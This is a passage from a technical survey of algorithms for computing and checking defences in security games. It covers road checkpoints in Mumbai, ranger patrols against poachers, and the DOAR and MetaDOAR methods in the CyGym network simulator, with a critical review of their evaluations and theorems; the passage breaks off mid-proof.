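Rudolph and colleagues compared seven learning algorithms on five games. They tried 50 settings for each algorithm in each game with three random seeds, then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds, for 7,000 runs of 10 million steps each. PSRO, with DQN as its oracle, did poorly in three of the games. In one version of Hex, the same settings reached an exact equilibrium with some seeds but not others. Three general-purpose policy-gradient methods, including PPO, performed best overall. These methods train by playing against themselves, with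 a bonus for keeping their choices random. The best bonuses were between 0.05 and 0.2, while common software libraries set them between 0 and 0.01, which may explain why earlier papers found PPO weak in such games.

In the game where PSRO sometimes succeeded, the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins, so a pool needs only one good policy for that side. In games that require mixing, PSRO has to build the mixture one learned response at a time, and 10 million steps are not enough for many rounds.

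Better oracles alone might not fix this. Rudolph and colleagues also ran fictitious play, in which each player repeatedly best-responds to the average of the opponent's past policies, using exact best responses. After 512 rounds, its exploitability in three of the hidden-move games was between 0.10 and 0.29, on a scale where a win is worth 1. A variant of CFR reached 0.001 or less in all three. This is only indirect evidence about PSRO, because fictitious play is not double oracle.

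The comparison covers only the original PSRO, not the later variants described in earlier sections. Rudolph and colleagues add that four of their games are similar to one another and that every algorithm seemed to be still improving at 10 million steps. Their hypothesis covers only two-player zero-sum games, so it doesn't directly support training a network defender by self-play when the attacker's gain differs from the defender's loss. It is also about how to produce a good policy, and measuring how good a policy is still requires a best response.

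### What carries over to security games

The KataGo results apply most directly to testing a defence after a fix. Replaying the old attack against the patched defence shows only that the old attack no longer works, so the evaluator has to train a new attacker each time. The AlphaZero and chess experiments also show that an attacker that never succeeds needs to start training against an easier opponent, for example a weakened version of the defence. Reporting the attacker's compute as a share of the defender's, as both KataGo papers do, would let readers judge how much effort went into finding an exploit.

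ISMCTS-BR itself transfers less well to security games because it must list every hidden possibility and its probability. Two-player hold'em has at most 1,326 hands to consider. If each of 13 computers in a network could be in one of four conditions that the attacker can't see, there would be about 67 million combinations, not counting the defender's plans. Timbers and colleagues acknowledge this limit and suggest drawing samples from a learned model instead.

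KataGo's attackers also faced one fixed program, whereas a defender in a security game may draw from a pool of policies. Wang and colleagues found that the attack on KataGo's newest version also worked well on a version from about a quarter of the way through its training, but not on a much earlier one. An attacker trained only against the newest policy in a pool could therefore do badly against the mixture, making the mixture look less exploitable than it is.

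Scores are also harder to interpret in simulated network games than in Go. A perfect Go player would win at least half its games against anyone if it played both colours equally, so losing 97% is obviously a failure. The value of a simulated network game is usually unknown. If an attacker earns 30 points an episode, the defence may be poor, or 30 may be the least that any defence could concede. To find out which, the evaluator would also have to learn a best response for the defender. An attacker trained in a simulator may also be exploiting the simulator's scoring rules, as the early-passing exploit did in Go, rather than a weakness that exists in a real network.

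Evaluators can first check an exploiter on small cases. Timbers and colleagues solved small Scotland Yard maps exactly before turning to the full game. Someone testing a network defence could likewise shrink the simulator until an exact best response is computable, then run the same exploiter on it. This can expose a bad exploiter, but a good score on the small version may not hold on the full one. Against random play, ISMCTS-BR found 98% of the possible gain in Leduc poker and 90% in limit hold'em, a much larger game.

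## Patrols and road networks: exact, learned and certified responses

The surest way to check a defence is to compute the attacker's exact best response in the full game. Researchers can do this for road checkpoints across an entire city, but for a ranger who tracks a poacher by footprints, they can do it only on a toy map. On larger maps they have to train a simulated poacher instead.

### Checkpoints on a road map

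After the 2008 attacks in Mumbai, the city's police began scheduling a limited number of inspection checkpoints on its roads. *A Double Oracle Algorithm for Zero-Sum Security Games on Graphs* (Jain, Korzhyk and colleagues, 2011) models this as a game on a road map. The attacker starts from one of a few entry points, such as a landing place on the coast, and chooses a route to a target. The defender places $k$ checkpoints on roads. If the route crosses a checkpoint, the attack fails and both sides get nothing. Otherwise the attacker gains the target's value and the defender loses the same amount. Neither side sees the other's choice in advance.

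The payoff table is far too large to write down. With 20 junctions and a road between every pair, there are about 2 billion ways to place five checkpoints and about 6.6 × 10^18 routes.

An earlier method, RANGER, got around this by adding up the probabilities that each road along a route has a checkpoint. The sum overstates the chance of catching the attacker whenever two checkpoints can land on the same route, because the defender only needs to catch the attacker once. Suppose three parallel roads lead to a target worth 1, and a single road continues from there to a target worth 2. With two checkpoints, RANGER covers each parallel road with probability 0.6 and the last road with probability 0.2, and predicts that the attacker gains 0.4 at either target. An attacker who chooses the second target actually gains between 0.53 and 0.8, depending on how the defender pairs up the checkpoints. The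 best possible defence limits the attacker's gain to 0.44, so RANGER's prediction of 0.4 is lower than any defence can achieve. The error grows without limit as the second target becomes more valuable.

Jain and colleagues tested RANGER's defences against an exact attacker on maps of southern Mumbai. The defences were suboptimal on 90% of the maps with 45 junctions and on all of those with 129. On average, they lost 215 more than the optimal defence on the smaller maps and 250 more on the larger ones. A typical target was worth 500.

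### Two integer programs

Their own algorithm, RUGGED, is double oracle with an exact oracle for each side. Let $q_j$ be the probability that the attacker takes route $j$, and $T_j$ the value of the target at its end. The defender's oracle sets $y_e = 1$ for each road that gets a checkpoint and $z_j = 1$ for each blocked route:

$$\max \sum_j q_j T_j z_j \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_j \le \sum_{e \in \text{route } j} y_e, \quad \sum_e y_e \le k, \quad y_e \in \{0,1\}, \quad 0 \le z_j \le 1$$

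The first constraint lets a route count as blocked only if one of its roads has a checkpoint. The limit of 1 on $z_j$ prevents the double counting that made RANGER inaccurate.

For the attacker, let $p_i$ be the probability of checkpoint placement $i$, and set $x_e = 1$ for each road on the route. For a given target $t$, the oracle solves

$$\max \; T_t \sum_i p_i (1 - z_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad z_i \ge x_e \text{ for every road } e \text{ in placement } i$$

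with further constraints that make the chosen roads form a route from an entry point to $t$. It repeats this for every target and keeps the best route. The sums run only over the pools, which are small, but the search covers every route on the map.

These are integer programs, linear problems in which some variables must be whole numbers. A solver tracks the best solution it has found and an upper limit on what the unexplored choices could achieve, and it stops when the two are equal. Reinforcement learning does not produce an upper limit of this kind.

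Both oracle problems are NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case quickly. McMahan and colleagues could use Dijkstra's algorithm for their robot because the penalties for being seen add up along its path. Here, a second checkpoint has no further effect on an attacker who has already been caught, so the danger of a road depends on the roads taken before it.

Jain and colleagues prove the attacker's problem hard by reduction from 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false values of $n$ variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each of which can be satisfied in three ways. Each condition becomes a stretch of three parallel roads, one for each way, labelled with the variable and value it requires. Each variable becomes a stretch of two parallel roads, one labelled with that variable being true and the other with it being false. The defender chooses with equal probability among $2n$ placements,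 each of which blocks every road with one particular label. Any route uses at least one of the two labels for each variable, so the defender blocks it at least half the time. A route that is blocked exactly half the time uses only one label for each variable, so its labels give a solution to the 3-SAT problem.

### Fast responses first, exact ones to finish

RUGGED took nine and a half hours to place four checkpoints on a map with 252 junctions. *Security Scheduling for Real-world Networks* (Jain, Conitzer and Tambe, 2013) describes its successor, SNARES, which first tries a quick heuristic for each player.

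The defender's heuristic places checkpoints one at a time, always on the road that carries the most expected damage along routes still open. The attacker's heuristic is a version of Dijkstra's algorithm that tracks, at each junction, which placements would already have intercepted the attacker. It can miss the best route because it keeps only one route to each junction. If a heuristic response gains more than 0.001 over the current mixture, it joins the pool. If not, SNARES runs the integer program, and the loop ends only when neither integer program finds a gain above 0.001.

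On random networks with 50 junctions, the attacker's integer program ran in 16% of rounds and the defender's in under 2%. The heuristics cut the average time from 330 seconds to 4.5 seconds. The table gives times in seconds for four checkpoints on maps of southern Mumbai.

| Junctions | RUGGED | SNARES |
|---|---|---|
| 45 | 33 | 8 |
| 129 | 3,140 | 21 |
| 252 | 34,345 | 31 |

SNARES also starts with better pools. It finds the smallest set of roads that cuts the entry points off from the most valuable target and samples checkpoint placements from that set. It then adds an evading route for each placement. A poor starting pool can be worse than none, as initializing RUGGED with random placements raised its time from 330 to 435 seconds.

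With both improvements, SNARES solved the full Mumbai road network, which has 9,503 junctions and 20,416 streets. With eight targets, it took 27 seconds for one checkpoint, 7,289 seconds for five and 101 seconds for fifteen. Intermediate numbers of checkpoints are the hardest to solve, so the runtime at one setting is a poor guide to the runtime at another.

The defender would still have a guarantee without its integer program. The greedy placement blocks at least 63% of the damage that the best placement could. Jain, Conitzer and Tambe prove that the final defence would do at least as well as playing optimally 63% of the time and leaving the roads open the rest. If the most valuable target is worth 100 and the optimal loss is 20, the defender would lose at most about 49. The proof holds only if the attacker's integer program is kept, because the attacker's heuristic has no bound.

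### Rangers, poachers and footprints

The checkpoint game is solvable partly because the attacker chooses a whole route in advance and the checkpoints don't move. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Security Games with Real-Time Information* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2019) studies patrols in which both sides adjust as they go.

The game takes place on a square grid. A poacher enters at a random point with a few snares, and a ranger starts at a patrol post. At each step, both move one cell or stand still, and the poacher may also set a snare. Each snare catches an animal with a probability that depends on how many animals live in its cell. The ranger earns points for removing snares and for catching the poacher, and loses points when a snare catches an animal. The game is zero-sum. Both players leave footprints, but each sees the other's footprints only in the cell they are standing in.

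On a 5 × 5 grid with 25 steps, the possible histories of movements and footprints give more than 10^20 situations that a player can tell apart, and computing an exact best response is no longer feasible.

DeDOL, the algorithm in the paper, is a version of PSRO whose responders are deep Q-networks. Each network takes as input a stack of grid maps that record the footprints seen so far, the player's own trail and position, the animal density and the time. The maps give the network an incomplete memory, because they show where a footprint was but not when the player saw it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the networks cannot represent every policy. They also tried an actor-critic learner, which did not converge, and they suspect that it was learning an average of many different patrol routes.

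PSRO usually starts from randomly initialised networks, and training against a useless opponent may produce a useless response. DeDOL instead starts from sensible rules for both players. The poacher wanders at random but favours directions with more animals and takes account of footprints. Wildlife experts picked the poacher's settings as the most realistic. The ranger heads for the edge of the grid, walks along it until footprints appear and then follows them.

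Each round then runs as follows:

1. Fill in the payoff table and solve the restricted game, as in any PSRO run.
2. Train a new network for each player against the other's equilibrium mixture, except that with probability 0.15 the opponent comes from the whole pool with equal weights. This guards against a response that beats only one particular mixture.
3. Check each new network against the pure equilibrium mixture, and add it to the pool only if it does at least as well as every earlier network.
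4. If neither passes, train both again without the extra randomness. If neither passes this time either, stop.

One network has trouble learning to handle a poacher who might come from any corner, so DeDOL first runs the loop separately for each entry point, in what the paper calls local modes. It then merges the pools and continues on the full game, in the global mode.

### What checked the learned poachers

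On the 3 × 3 grid, where a game lasts four steps, Wang and colleagues computed the exact poacher response to each ranger mixture. On larger grids they trained a new poacher network for longer than in the loop, and also tried the original rule-based poacher, which never did better than the network. The table shows the ranger's expected score against these poachers in the best round of each run. Each grid size has two maps, one with animals spread at random and one with animals clustered as they might be along a mountain range.

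| Map | Edge-walking rule | Ordinary PSRO | DeDOL, global only | DeDOL, local then global | DeDOL, local only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3, random | −0.04 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.71 |
| 3 × 3, clustered | −0.09 | 0.52 | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| 5 × 5, random | −1.91 | −8.98 | −1.63 | −0.42 | −0.25 |
| 5 × 5, clustered | −1.16 | −9.09 | −0.43 | 0.60 | −2.41 |
| 7 × 7, random | −4.06 | −10.65 | −2.00 | −0.54 | −1.72 |
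| 7 × 7, clustered | −4.25 | −10.08 | −4.15 | −2.35 | −2.62 |

The first two rows are exact up to the choice of round. In both, DeDOL beat ordinary PSRO but did worse than counterfactual regret minimisation, the standard method for poker, which scored 1.01 and 1.05 in the same day of computing. That method has to traverse the whole game tree, so it could not be used on the larger grids.

Small differences in these rows mean little. On the clustered 3 × 3 map, the paper reports two scores for global-only DeDOL with the same settings, 0.64 in the tuning experiment and 0.75 here. That difference is as large as the gap between 0.75 and 0.86.

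The other four rows use learned poachers, so each score is only an upper limit on what the ranger can count on. Ordinary PSRO therefore does at least as badly as its scores indicate, but DeDOL's better scores may be too high. Taking the best round makes this problem worse, because each round's mixture faced its own trained poacher, and the highest score may go to the mixture whose poacher learned least.

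The evidence that the networks learn good responses comes from a four-step game on the 3 × 3 grid, where a trained ranger came close to the exact best response against a single opponent, the rule-based poacher. The 7 × 7 game lasts 75 steps, and DeDOL completed only four or five rounds in five days of computing. Wang and colleagues write that approximating the equilibrium needs more rounds.

In a follow-up, *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Green Security Games with Real-Time Information*, Sharma, Dickerson and Tokekar (2022) trained an actor-critic network with a memory unit to play the ranger on the 7 × 7 grid. It matched DeDOL after about 27 hours of training, compared with DeDOL's five days. But it was trained and tested only against the rule-based poacher, whereas DeDOL prepares for poachers that adapt, so the comparison gives little information about exploitability. A version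 trained ten times as long generalised badly, and Sharma and colleagues suspect it had begun to memorise its inputs. The shorter run does suggest that actor-critic learning can work in this game with a suitable network, so it might be worth reviving to train a second kind of poacher for testing.

### Poachers modelled from data

*Robust Optimization with Diffusion Models for Green Security* (2025) introduces DiffOracle, which models the attacker with a diffusion model trained on park records of poaching. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise step by step into samples that resemble its training data. Here each sample is a set of snare counts, one per square kilometre of a park, based on recent patrols and terrain. The ranger divides a budget of patrol hours among the squares and may randomise between such plans.

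The model may be wrong, so DiffOracle plans for the worst distribution of snares that is close to it. "Close" means within a fixed Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The attacker's best response then has a formula. If $m(z)$ is the model's probability of snare pattern $z$ and $p$ is the ranger's mixture, the worst nearby distribution is

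$$\tau(z) \;\propto\; m(z)\, e^{-\gamma U_D(p,z)}$$

where $U_D$ is the amount of wildlife left and $\gamma$ depends on how much divergence the analyst allows. Suppose the model gives equal odds to two patterns, one that leaves 10 animals and one that leaves 6. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the worst-case distribution gives the second pattern a probability of 88%.

Each such distribution enters the attacker's pool as a single policy. This is necessary because a finite list of snare patterns has no well-defined divergence from a continuous model, while a mixture of distributions within the divergence limit also stays within it. A sampling method draws patterns from the reweighted model to estimate payoffs.

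The convergence theorem states that the loop ends after finitely many rounds, with high probability at an approximate equilibrium. It assumes that extra patrol effort has smoothly diminishing returns and that the number of snares has an upper limit. It also requires a number of samples that grows quickly, more than 7,000 times as many in round 30 as in round 1. The experiments depart from these conditions in three ways:

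- They use 500 samples in every round and stop after 30 rounds.
- They pick one value of $\gamma$ by its performance on validation data. A fixed limit on divergence would generally need a different $\gamma$ for each ranger mixture.
- Their formula for wildlife cannot go below zero. In a square so heavily poached that a little patrolling saves nothing, the ranger's gradient-based oracle gets no signal to send more effort, even if a lot of effort would help.

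DiffOracle cut average regret by 62% to 74% compared with planning directly on the diffusion model, in tests on records from Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda and on synthetic data. Regret is how far the ranger's result fell short of what the best plan would have achieved against the poaching that took place. Most of the gain seems to come from the robust planning, since the diffusion model's forecast error was only 3% to 4% lower than that of simpler models.

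These results concern past poachers rather than a best-responding one. The park data are also counts of detected activity, and rangers detect little where they seldom go. The formula for $\tau$ only reweights the probabilities in $m$, so a pattern with zero probability under $m$ keeps zero probability for every $\gamma$. DiffOracle therefore protects against errors in the model's frequencies, but not against a poacher who does something that has zero probability under the model.

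### Learned proposals with an exact check

*CAP-DO* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses learning to supply good starting pools, as SNARES does with its opening placements. It is meant for defenders who must solve many similar games, such as an airport that revises its screening as passenger numbers and threats change. The available actions stay the same across these games, but the payoffs change.

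In the test game, the defender inspects three of $T$ targets and the attacker strikes three. Each new game, or context, has its own target values, inspection costs and effectiveness, and its own bonuses for attacking certain pairs of targets together. CAP-DO works in two stages:

1. Before deployment, it solves 100 or 200 training games. It marks an action as useful if a best response added it to a pool or if it appears in the final mixture, and trains a ranking model for each player to predict the useful actions from the payoffs.
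2. For each new game, it scores every action, puts the top 50 for each player into the pools and runs ordinary double oracle with exact best responses.

After each round it computes the gap between the two bounds on the game's value:

$$\Delta(p,q) = \max_a U_A(p,a) - \min_d U_A(d,q)$$

The algorithm accepts the pair if the gap is at most 0.05 after dividing by a measure of the payoff scale. If it reaches the round limit first, it passes the game to another solver or reports it as uncertified. The gap bounds both players' possible gains in the full game, and the proof does not depend on where the pools came from, so a ranking model that proposes the wrong actions can't make a bad defence pass.

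A certificate is computed for one set of payoffs, but Wang and colleagues prove that if no payoff changes by more than $\delta$, the gap of a given pair of strategies changes by at most $2\delta$. An analyst can therefore apply the certificate to a slightly different game, or allow for errors in the payoff estimates, provided those errors have a known limit.

### How much the proposals save

The table compares CAP-DO, using the stronger of its two ranking models, with a hand-written rule that favours valuable targets that take few resources to inspect. Both methods start with 50 actions per player.

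| Actions per player | Round limit | Games certified: CAP-DO | Games certified: rule | Best-response calls: CAP-DO | Best-response calls: rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,060 | 3 | 88% | 74% | 3.8 | 5.8 |
| 4,060 | 10 | 100% | not stated | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| 9,880 | 3 | 91% | 53% | not stated | not stated |
| 9,880 | 10 | 100% | not stated | 4.4 | 9.3 |

Ordinary double oracle, starting from smaller pools, certified under 1% of the 4,060-action games within three rounds. A ranking model that was not given the current payoffs needed about four more rounds than CAP-DO. Much of the benefit therefore comes from adapting the proposals to each game.

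CAP-DO's saving in time is smaller than its saving in calls because it has to score every action. With 9,880 actions per player, this takes about 0.12 seconds per game. CAP-DO makes about five fewer best-response calls than the rule, which saves two and a half rounds of the loop. Ignoring the rule's own running time, CAP-DO is therefore faster only if a round takes more than about 0.05 seconds.

Preparation takes another 299 seconds, nearly all of it spent solving the 100 training games at about 2.9 seconds each. If solving a new game from scratch also takes 2.9 seconds, CAP-DO can save at most about 2.7 seconds per game, so it needs at least 110 new games to make up for the preparation time. If the defender has already solved the training games, only the learning remains, which takes 13 seconds.

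### What a weak heuristic costs

A bad heuristic visibly slows SNARES or CAP-DO. RUGGED's random start took 105 seconds longer and ended at the same value, and CAP-DO reports a game as uncertified when its proposals are too poor to repair within the limit. In DeDOL, a badly trained poacher adds no time, but it raises the ranger's reported score and can end the loop early.

Exactness matters more on the attacker's side. Wang and colleagues tested a shortcut that checks only whether the attacker can gain, on games with 560 actions per player. The shortcut wrongly accepted 36% of the time with the weaker ranking model and 9% with the stronger one, because the defender could still improve. The cap on the defender's loss still held because it needs only the attacker's oracle, so a defender who can compute only one exact oracle should compute the attacker's. Researchers found RANGER's failures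 by computing exact attacker responses, although RANGER computed no best responses.

CAP-DO's exact oracle evaluates all 9,880 actions one by one against the current mixture, and the ranking model also has to score every action. A road network has too many routes to list, so an integer program could replace the exact oracle's loop, but the proposals would have to come from something other than a ranking of every action. In the 7 × 7 poaching game, a learned model could still propose policies for the pools, but neither side has an exact oracle to certify the result.

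## CyGym: the DOAR and MetaDOAR heuristics

Simulated computer networks pose the same difficulty as the poaching game on a larger scale, because each side can act on many machines in a single move. Michael Lanier and Yevgeniy Vorobeychik built the CyGym simulator to study such games. They introduced DOAR, a method for learning responses in the simulator, in *CyGym*, and extended it to thousands of machines with MetaDOAR in *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*. A theorem limits how far MetaDOAR's responses can fall short of the best one. Few methods for learning responses have such a guarantee, so it matters whether the theorem covers MetaDOAR as they ran it.

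### The simulator and the Volt Typhoon scenario

CyGym simulates a network of connected machines in discrete time steps. Each machine has an operating system and applications and generates workloads, which are units of productive work that can run on that machine or on a neighbour. Exploits come from the vulnerability database of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and each works only on machines with particular software. The attacker starts without knowing the network's layout and discovers machines by probing from those already compromised. The defender knows the layout but cannot see which machines are compromised, so it relies on an anomaly detector. The defender can clean machines, upgrade software, block connections or restore the network from a saved checkpoint, and several of these actions interrupt work.

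US agencies say that Volt Typhoon, a state-sponsored hacking campaign, has been compromising critical infrastructure since at least mid-2021. The scenario named after it has Windows servers, including three domain controllers, which manage logins for the other machines. In the main experiments, the network starts with ten machines and can grow to 20 as machines join and leave at random. At the start, 40% of the active machines are compromised, and the attacker permanently owns five more. An episode lasts 30 steps.

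The attacker earns 1 per step for each compromised machine, and the defender loses the same amount. The attacker also earns rewards for actions, such as 0.1 for each machine that a probe discovers and 10 for a compromise through a domain controller. The defender earns 1 for each finished workload and loses reward for most actions, for example 0.5 for a scan. Since finished workloads and the defender's action penalties do not affect the attacker's payoff, the game is general-sum.

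To speed up training, the attacker gets a potential-based bonus for raising the fraction of compromised machines. Such a bonus leaves the best response unchanged only if the potential is zero at the end of each episode. *CyGym* gives the formula for the bonus but does not state this condition. If the code does not set the final potential to zero, training slightly favours attackers that finish with many compromised machines.

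### How DOAR chooses an action

DOAR (Double Oracle with Actor Response Ascent) is a version of PSRO whose responses come from DDPG, the method with an actor that proposes actions and a critic that values them. The actor outputs a list of numbers between −1 and 1. The usual way to turn this list into an action is to take the largest number in each block, with one block for the type of action and others for its details. This works poorly when an action can target any set of machines, since ten machines already have 1,023 possible sets. Lanier and Vorobeychik therefore let the critic guide a search:

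1. For each machine, list every action aimed at that machine alone, along with the option of doing nothing.
2. Estimate the value of each option with the critic.
3. Keep the five options with the highest estimates.
4. Draw one of the five at random, with probability proportional to $e^{Q/\tau}$, where $Q$ is the estimate and $\tau = 0.5$.
5. Merge the draws for all machines into one joint action. It targets every machine whose draw was not "do nothing", uses all the exploits drawn and has a single action type.

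The number of critic evaluations grows linearly with the number of machines, while the number of sets doubles with each machine added. On an artificial two-dimensional value surface, DDPG's actor got stuck in a low-value region, and the search found a better point.

The draw in step 4 is close to uniform when the estimates are close. If one option is worth 0.1 more than each of four equal alternatives, DOAR chooses it only 23% of the time.

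### Combined actions the search can miss

Lanier and Vorobeychik point out that choosing an action for each machine separately can miss attacks that are only worthwhile in combination. Suppose attacking either of two machines alone is worth −1, because it raises an alarm, while attacking both at once is worth 5 and doing nothing is worth 0. For each machine, the search compares −1 with 0 and chooses to attack 12% of the time. It therefore attacks both machines in only 1.4% of decisions, even with a perfect critic.

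The same step can also combine good actions into a bad one. Suppose two servers can do each other's work. Cleaning either one is worth 1 to the defender, but cleaning both at once takes both offline, which stops the work and is worth −5. The search draws "clean" for each server 88% of the time, so it cleans both in 78% of decisions.

Merging also forces all the chosen machines to share one action type. If the search draws "clean" for one machine and "upgrade" for another, it applies the type with the higher index number to both. One machine then receives an action that may have scored badly for it in step 2. The algorithm returns the merged action without evaluating it. Using one more critic evaluation to compare the merged action with the best single-machine action could catch many of these mistakes, although it would not find the missed joint attack.

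Lanier and Vorobeychik accept the missed combinations because DOAR needs only a better response, not the best one. As the section on double oracle explained, finding a better response is enough to keep the loop going. But failing to find one does not justify stopping, because there may still be a better joint attack that the search is very unlikely to try.

The networks also seem to lack memory. In the ten-machine experiment, one defender observation has 120 numbers, and the defender's critic has 158 inputs, which must also describe the action. That leaves no room for a second observation, and the network's ordinary layers store nothing between steps. An attacker or defender trained this way can therefore do little to work out during an episode which opponent policy it faces, which is the hidden-opponent problem described earlier.

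### What beating two baselines shows

*CyGym* compares the final DOAR players with random players, which pick any available action at each step, and with a preset defence that scans every seven days and resets everything every 30 days. The table gives the attacker's average payoff.

| Attacker | DOAR defence | Random defence | No defence | Preset defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DOAR | 1,328 | 1,429 | 1,274 | 840 |
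| Random | 1,085 | 1,176 | 1,237 | 1,044 |
| Does nothing | 971 | 991 | 918 | 702 |

The DOAR attacker outperforms both alternatives against the DOAR defence. The DOAR defence gives the defender the highest payoff against the DOAR attacker, at −14.7 compared with −38.4 for no defence and −442 for the preset defence. Lanier and Vorobeychik call this "simply a confirmation" that the two strategies form an approximate equilibrium.

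The results do not support that conclusion. The paper uses the usual definition of an epsilon-equilibrium, under which no player can gain more than epsilon by switching to any other policy, but the table includes only two alternative attackers out of an enormous number. Neither gains, so the measured exploitability on the attacker's side is zero, but the true exploitability could be any size.

A random attacker is sometimes a good test. In the three-gate game, it exposes the faulty defence that never guards gate 3 by earning 2.48 against it, more than the 2.22 that the attacker's mixture earns. This works because an attack in that game is a single choice, which a random attacker can get right by luck. In CyGym, an attack can take up to 30 moves, and a random attacker is unlikely to carry out one that depends on making moves in the right order.

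The payoffs are also hard to judge because the table gives no indication of how much a best response would gain. An attacker who does nothing gets 971, presumably because machines that start out compromised keep adding to its payoff. The DOAR attacker gets 357 more, about three times the random attacker's gain.

The preset column shows how reusing an attacker trained against a different defence can mislead an evaluator. The DOAR attacker earns 840 against the preset defence, while the random attacker earns 1,044. Lanier and Vorobeychik acknowledge that the DOAR attack is not a best response there. This does not count against the equilibrium, since the attacker never trained against that defence. But against the DOAR attacker, the preset defence concedes 488 less than the DOAR defence, while against the random attacker it concedes only 41 less. Against an attacker trained specifically to beat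 it, the preset defence might concede more than the DOAR defence.

The reported spread of the DOAR attacker's payoffs is about 0.001, even though machines join and leave the network at random. The random attacker's spread is between 39 and 53 against every defence except DOAR's. The 0.001 figure therefore probably does not measure variation between independent training runs, which would be more useful for judging the oracle's reliability.

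A second experiment gives the attacker one zero-day exploit. The defender does not know which one, only which exploits are possible and how likely each is. The DOAR attacker earns 612 against the DOAR defence, compared with 468 for the random attacker and 240 for the idle one. The random attacker again does better than the DOAR attacker against the random defence, 712 to 645.

Weak responses could also affect the paper's findings about network size. In larger networks, the DOAR defender scans less often and more machines are compromised. Lanier and Vorobeychik explain that each scan does less good when there are more machines to check. That is plausible, but the same pattern could appear if the learner has more trouble finding good defences in larger networks. One could test this by training the defender much longer at the largest size and checking whether it still scans less.

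### MetaDOAR's choice of machines

DOAR evaluates options for every machine at every step, which becomes expensive with thousands of machines. MetaDOAR adds a small scoring model that decides which machines DOAR may act on. It applies to both the attacker and the defender and works as follows:

1. Describe each machine $i$ by a fixed random code that identifies it, its number of connections and whether it is visible or owned by the attacker. A small network turns this description into a vector $z_i$.
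2. Turn the player's current observation $o$ into a vector $h(o)$ of the same length with another small network.
3. Give the machine the score $z_i^\top h(o) + b$, where $b$ is a learned constant.
4. Keep the $k$ visible machines with the highest scores and run DOAR's search on them only.

For a network of $M$ machines, the number kept is

$$k = \max\{1,\; \alpha \lceil \log_{10} \max(10, M) \rceil\}$$

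With the default $\alpha = 1$, this allows one machine out of 10, three out of 1,000 and four out of 10,000.

After each step, training adjusts the networks so that the average score of the selected machines better predicts the reward the player received. If the reward was high, the scores of all the selected machines rise, including those of any that contributed nothing.

The target is the immediate reward, which is a poor guide when a move's benefit comes later. Suppose probing one machine earns 0.1 now and lets the attacker reach a domain controller worth 10 a few steps later, while attacking another machine earns 1 now. The training rule favours the second machine. If the first drops out of the top three, DOAR can no longer choose it, so its critic gets little data that could correct the mistake. Lanier and Vorobeychik call the rule heuristic, compare it to a crude division of the reward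 among machines, and claim no convergence guarantee.

### The cache of critic values

MetaDOAR also saves time by storing the critic's estimates. It rounds the vector $h(o)$ to three decimal places and stores each estimate under the rounded vector, the machine and the action. When the same combination comes up again, it reuses the estimate. The cache holds 50,000 entries and discards the least recently used ones when full.

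A stored estimate can be wrong if the network has changed in a way the rounded vector does not capture. To limit such errors, MetaDOAR deletes the estimates for a machine and its direct neighbours when something happens to that machine. It also discards entries after 50 cache steps, empties the whole cache every 200, and recomputes a random 1% of the estimates it would otherwise reuse.

Lanier and Vorobeychik varied how far the deletions spread on a network of 1,000 machines. Average utility was 136.0 when the deletions reached one connection away, 127.6 at four and 138.9 at ten. These differences are small relative to the error bars of up to 7.5 and show no trend. Spreading the deletions further raised the time to build the payoff table from 1.28 to 1.56 milliseconds and memory use by under 1%. Lanier and Vorobeychik do not claim that MetaDOAR matches DOAR's response when using the cache,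 and they give no bound on the error.

### A bound on the loss from pruning

The theorem concerns a single source of error, the restriction to a few machines. Fix the opponent's mixture. Let $Q^*(s,a)$ be the true value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing perfectly afterwards, $A(s)$ the set of all actions and $S(s)$ the set left after pruning. The pruning loss in state $s$ is

$$\Delta(s) = \max_{a \in A(s)} Q^*(s,a) - \max_{a \in S(s)} Q^*(s,a)$$

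It is zero whenever an optimal action survives the cut. Let $\Delta_{\max}$ be the largest pruning loss in any state.

Suppose MetaDOAR's policy $\pi$ always takes the best action in $S(s)$. Let $G(s)$ be the difference between the value of perfect play from state $s$ and the value of following $\pi$. This difference has two parts. The player loses at most $\Delta_{\max}$ by choosing from the pruned set now, and may lose more from the next state onwards, where the loss is discounted by $\gamma$. Therefore

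$$G(s) \;\le\; \Delta_{\max} + \gamma \max_{s'} G(s')$$

This holds in every state, including the one where $G$ is largest. Writing $G_{\max}$ for that largest value gives $G_{\max} \le \Delta_{\max} + \gamma G_{\max}$, and so

$$G_{\max} \;\le\; \frac{\Delta_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

The experiments use $\gamma = 0.99$, so a pruning loss of 0.01 per decision allows a total shortfall of 1, and a loss of 1 per decision allows a shortfall of 100. The players' average utility in the 1,000-machine game is about 140, so the bound is useful only if pruning loses very little per decision.

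The loss from pruning can be large, because MetaDOAR limits how many machines a player can act on in each step as well as which ones. Suppose 30 visible machines share a flaw, the defender does nothing, and the attacker earns 1 point per step for every compromised machine. An unrestricted attacker compromises all 30 at once. An attacker limited to three machines per step needs ten steps and gives up 27 points in the first step, 24 in the second and so on, 135 in total. The largest pruning loss is the 27 points from the first step, so the theorem's bound on the shortfall is 2,700. The bound is correct in this example, but it is about 20 times the actual loss and so a poor estimate of it.

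### What the theorem assumes

Lanier and Vorobeychik state most of the theorem's assumptions openly, but their method does not satisfy them:

- The policy must choose its action using the exact $Q^*$. MetaDOAR uses a learned critic and still picks an action for each machine separately, so it can miss a joint attack on two of the three machines it has kept.
- The player must be able to work out everything relevant about the current state from its observations. In CyGym the defender never sees which machines are compromised, and neither player sees which policy the opponent drew.
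- The opponent must act with fixed probabilities in each state. An opponent who draws one policy per episode doesn't do this, which is the hidden-opponent problem again.
- The cached values must be free of error, which the rounding and reuse do not guarantee.

The appendix also contains a mistake in its proof. It defines MetaDOAR's policy as one that picks some action from $S(s)$, and from this alone concludes that

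$$Q^*(s,\pi(s)) \;\ge\; \max_{a \in S(s)} Q^*(s,a)$$

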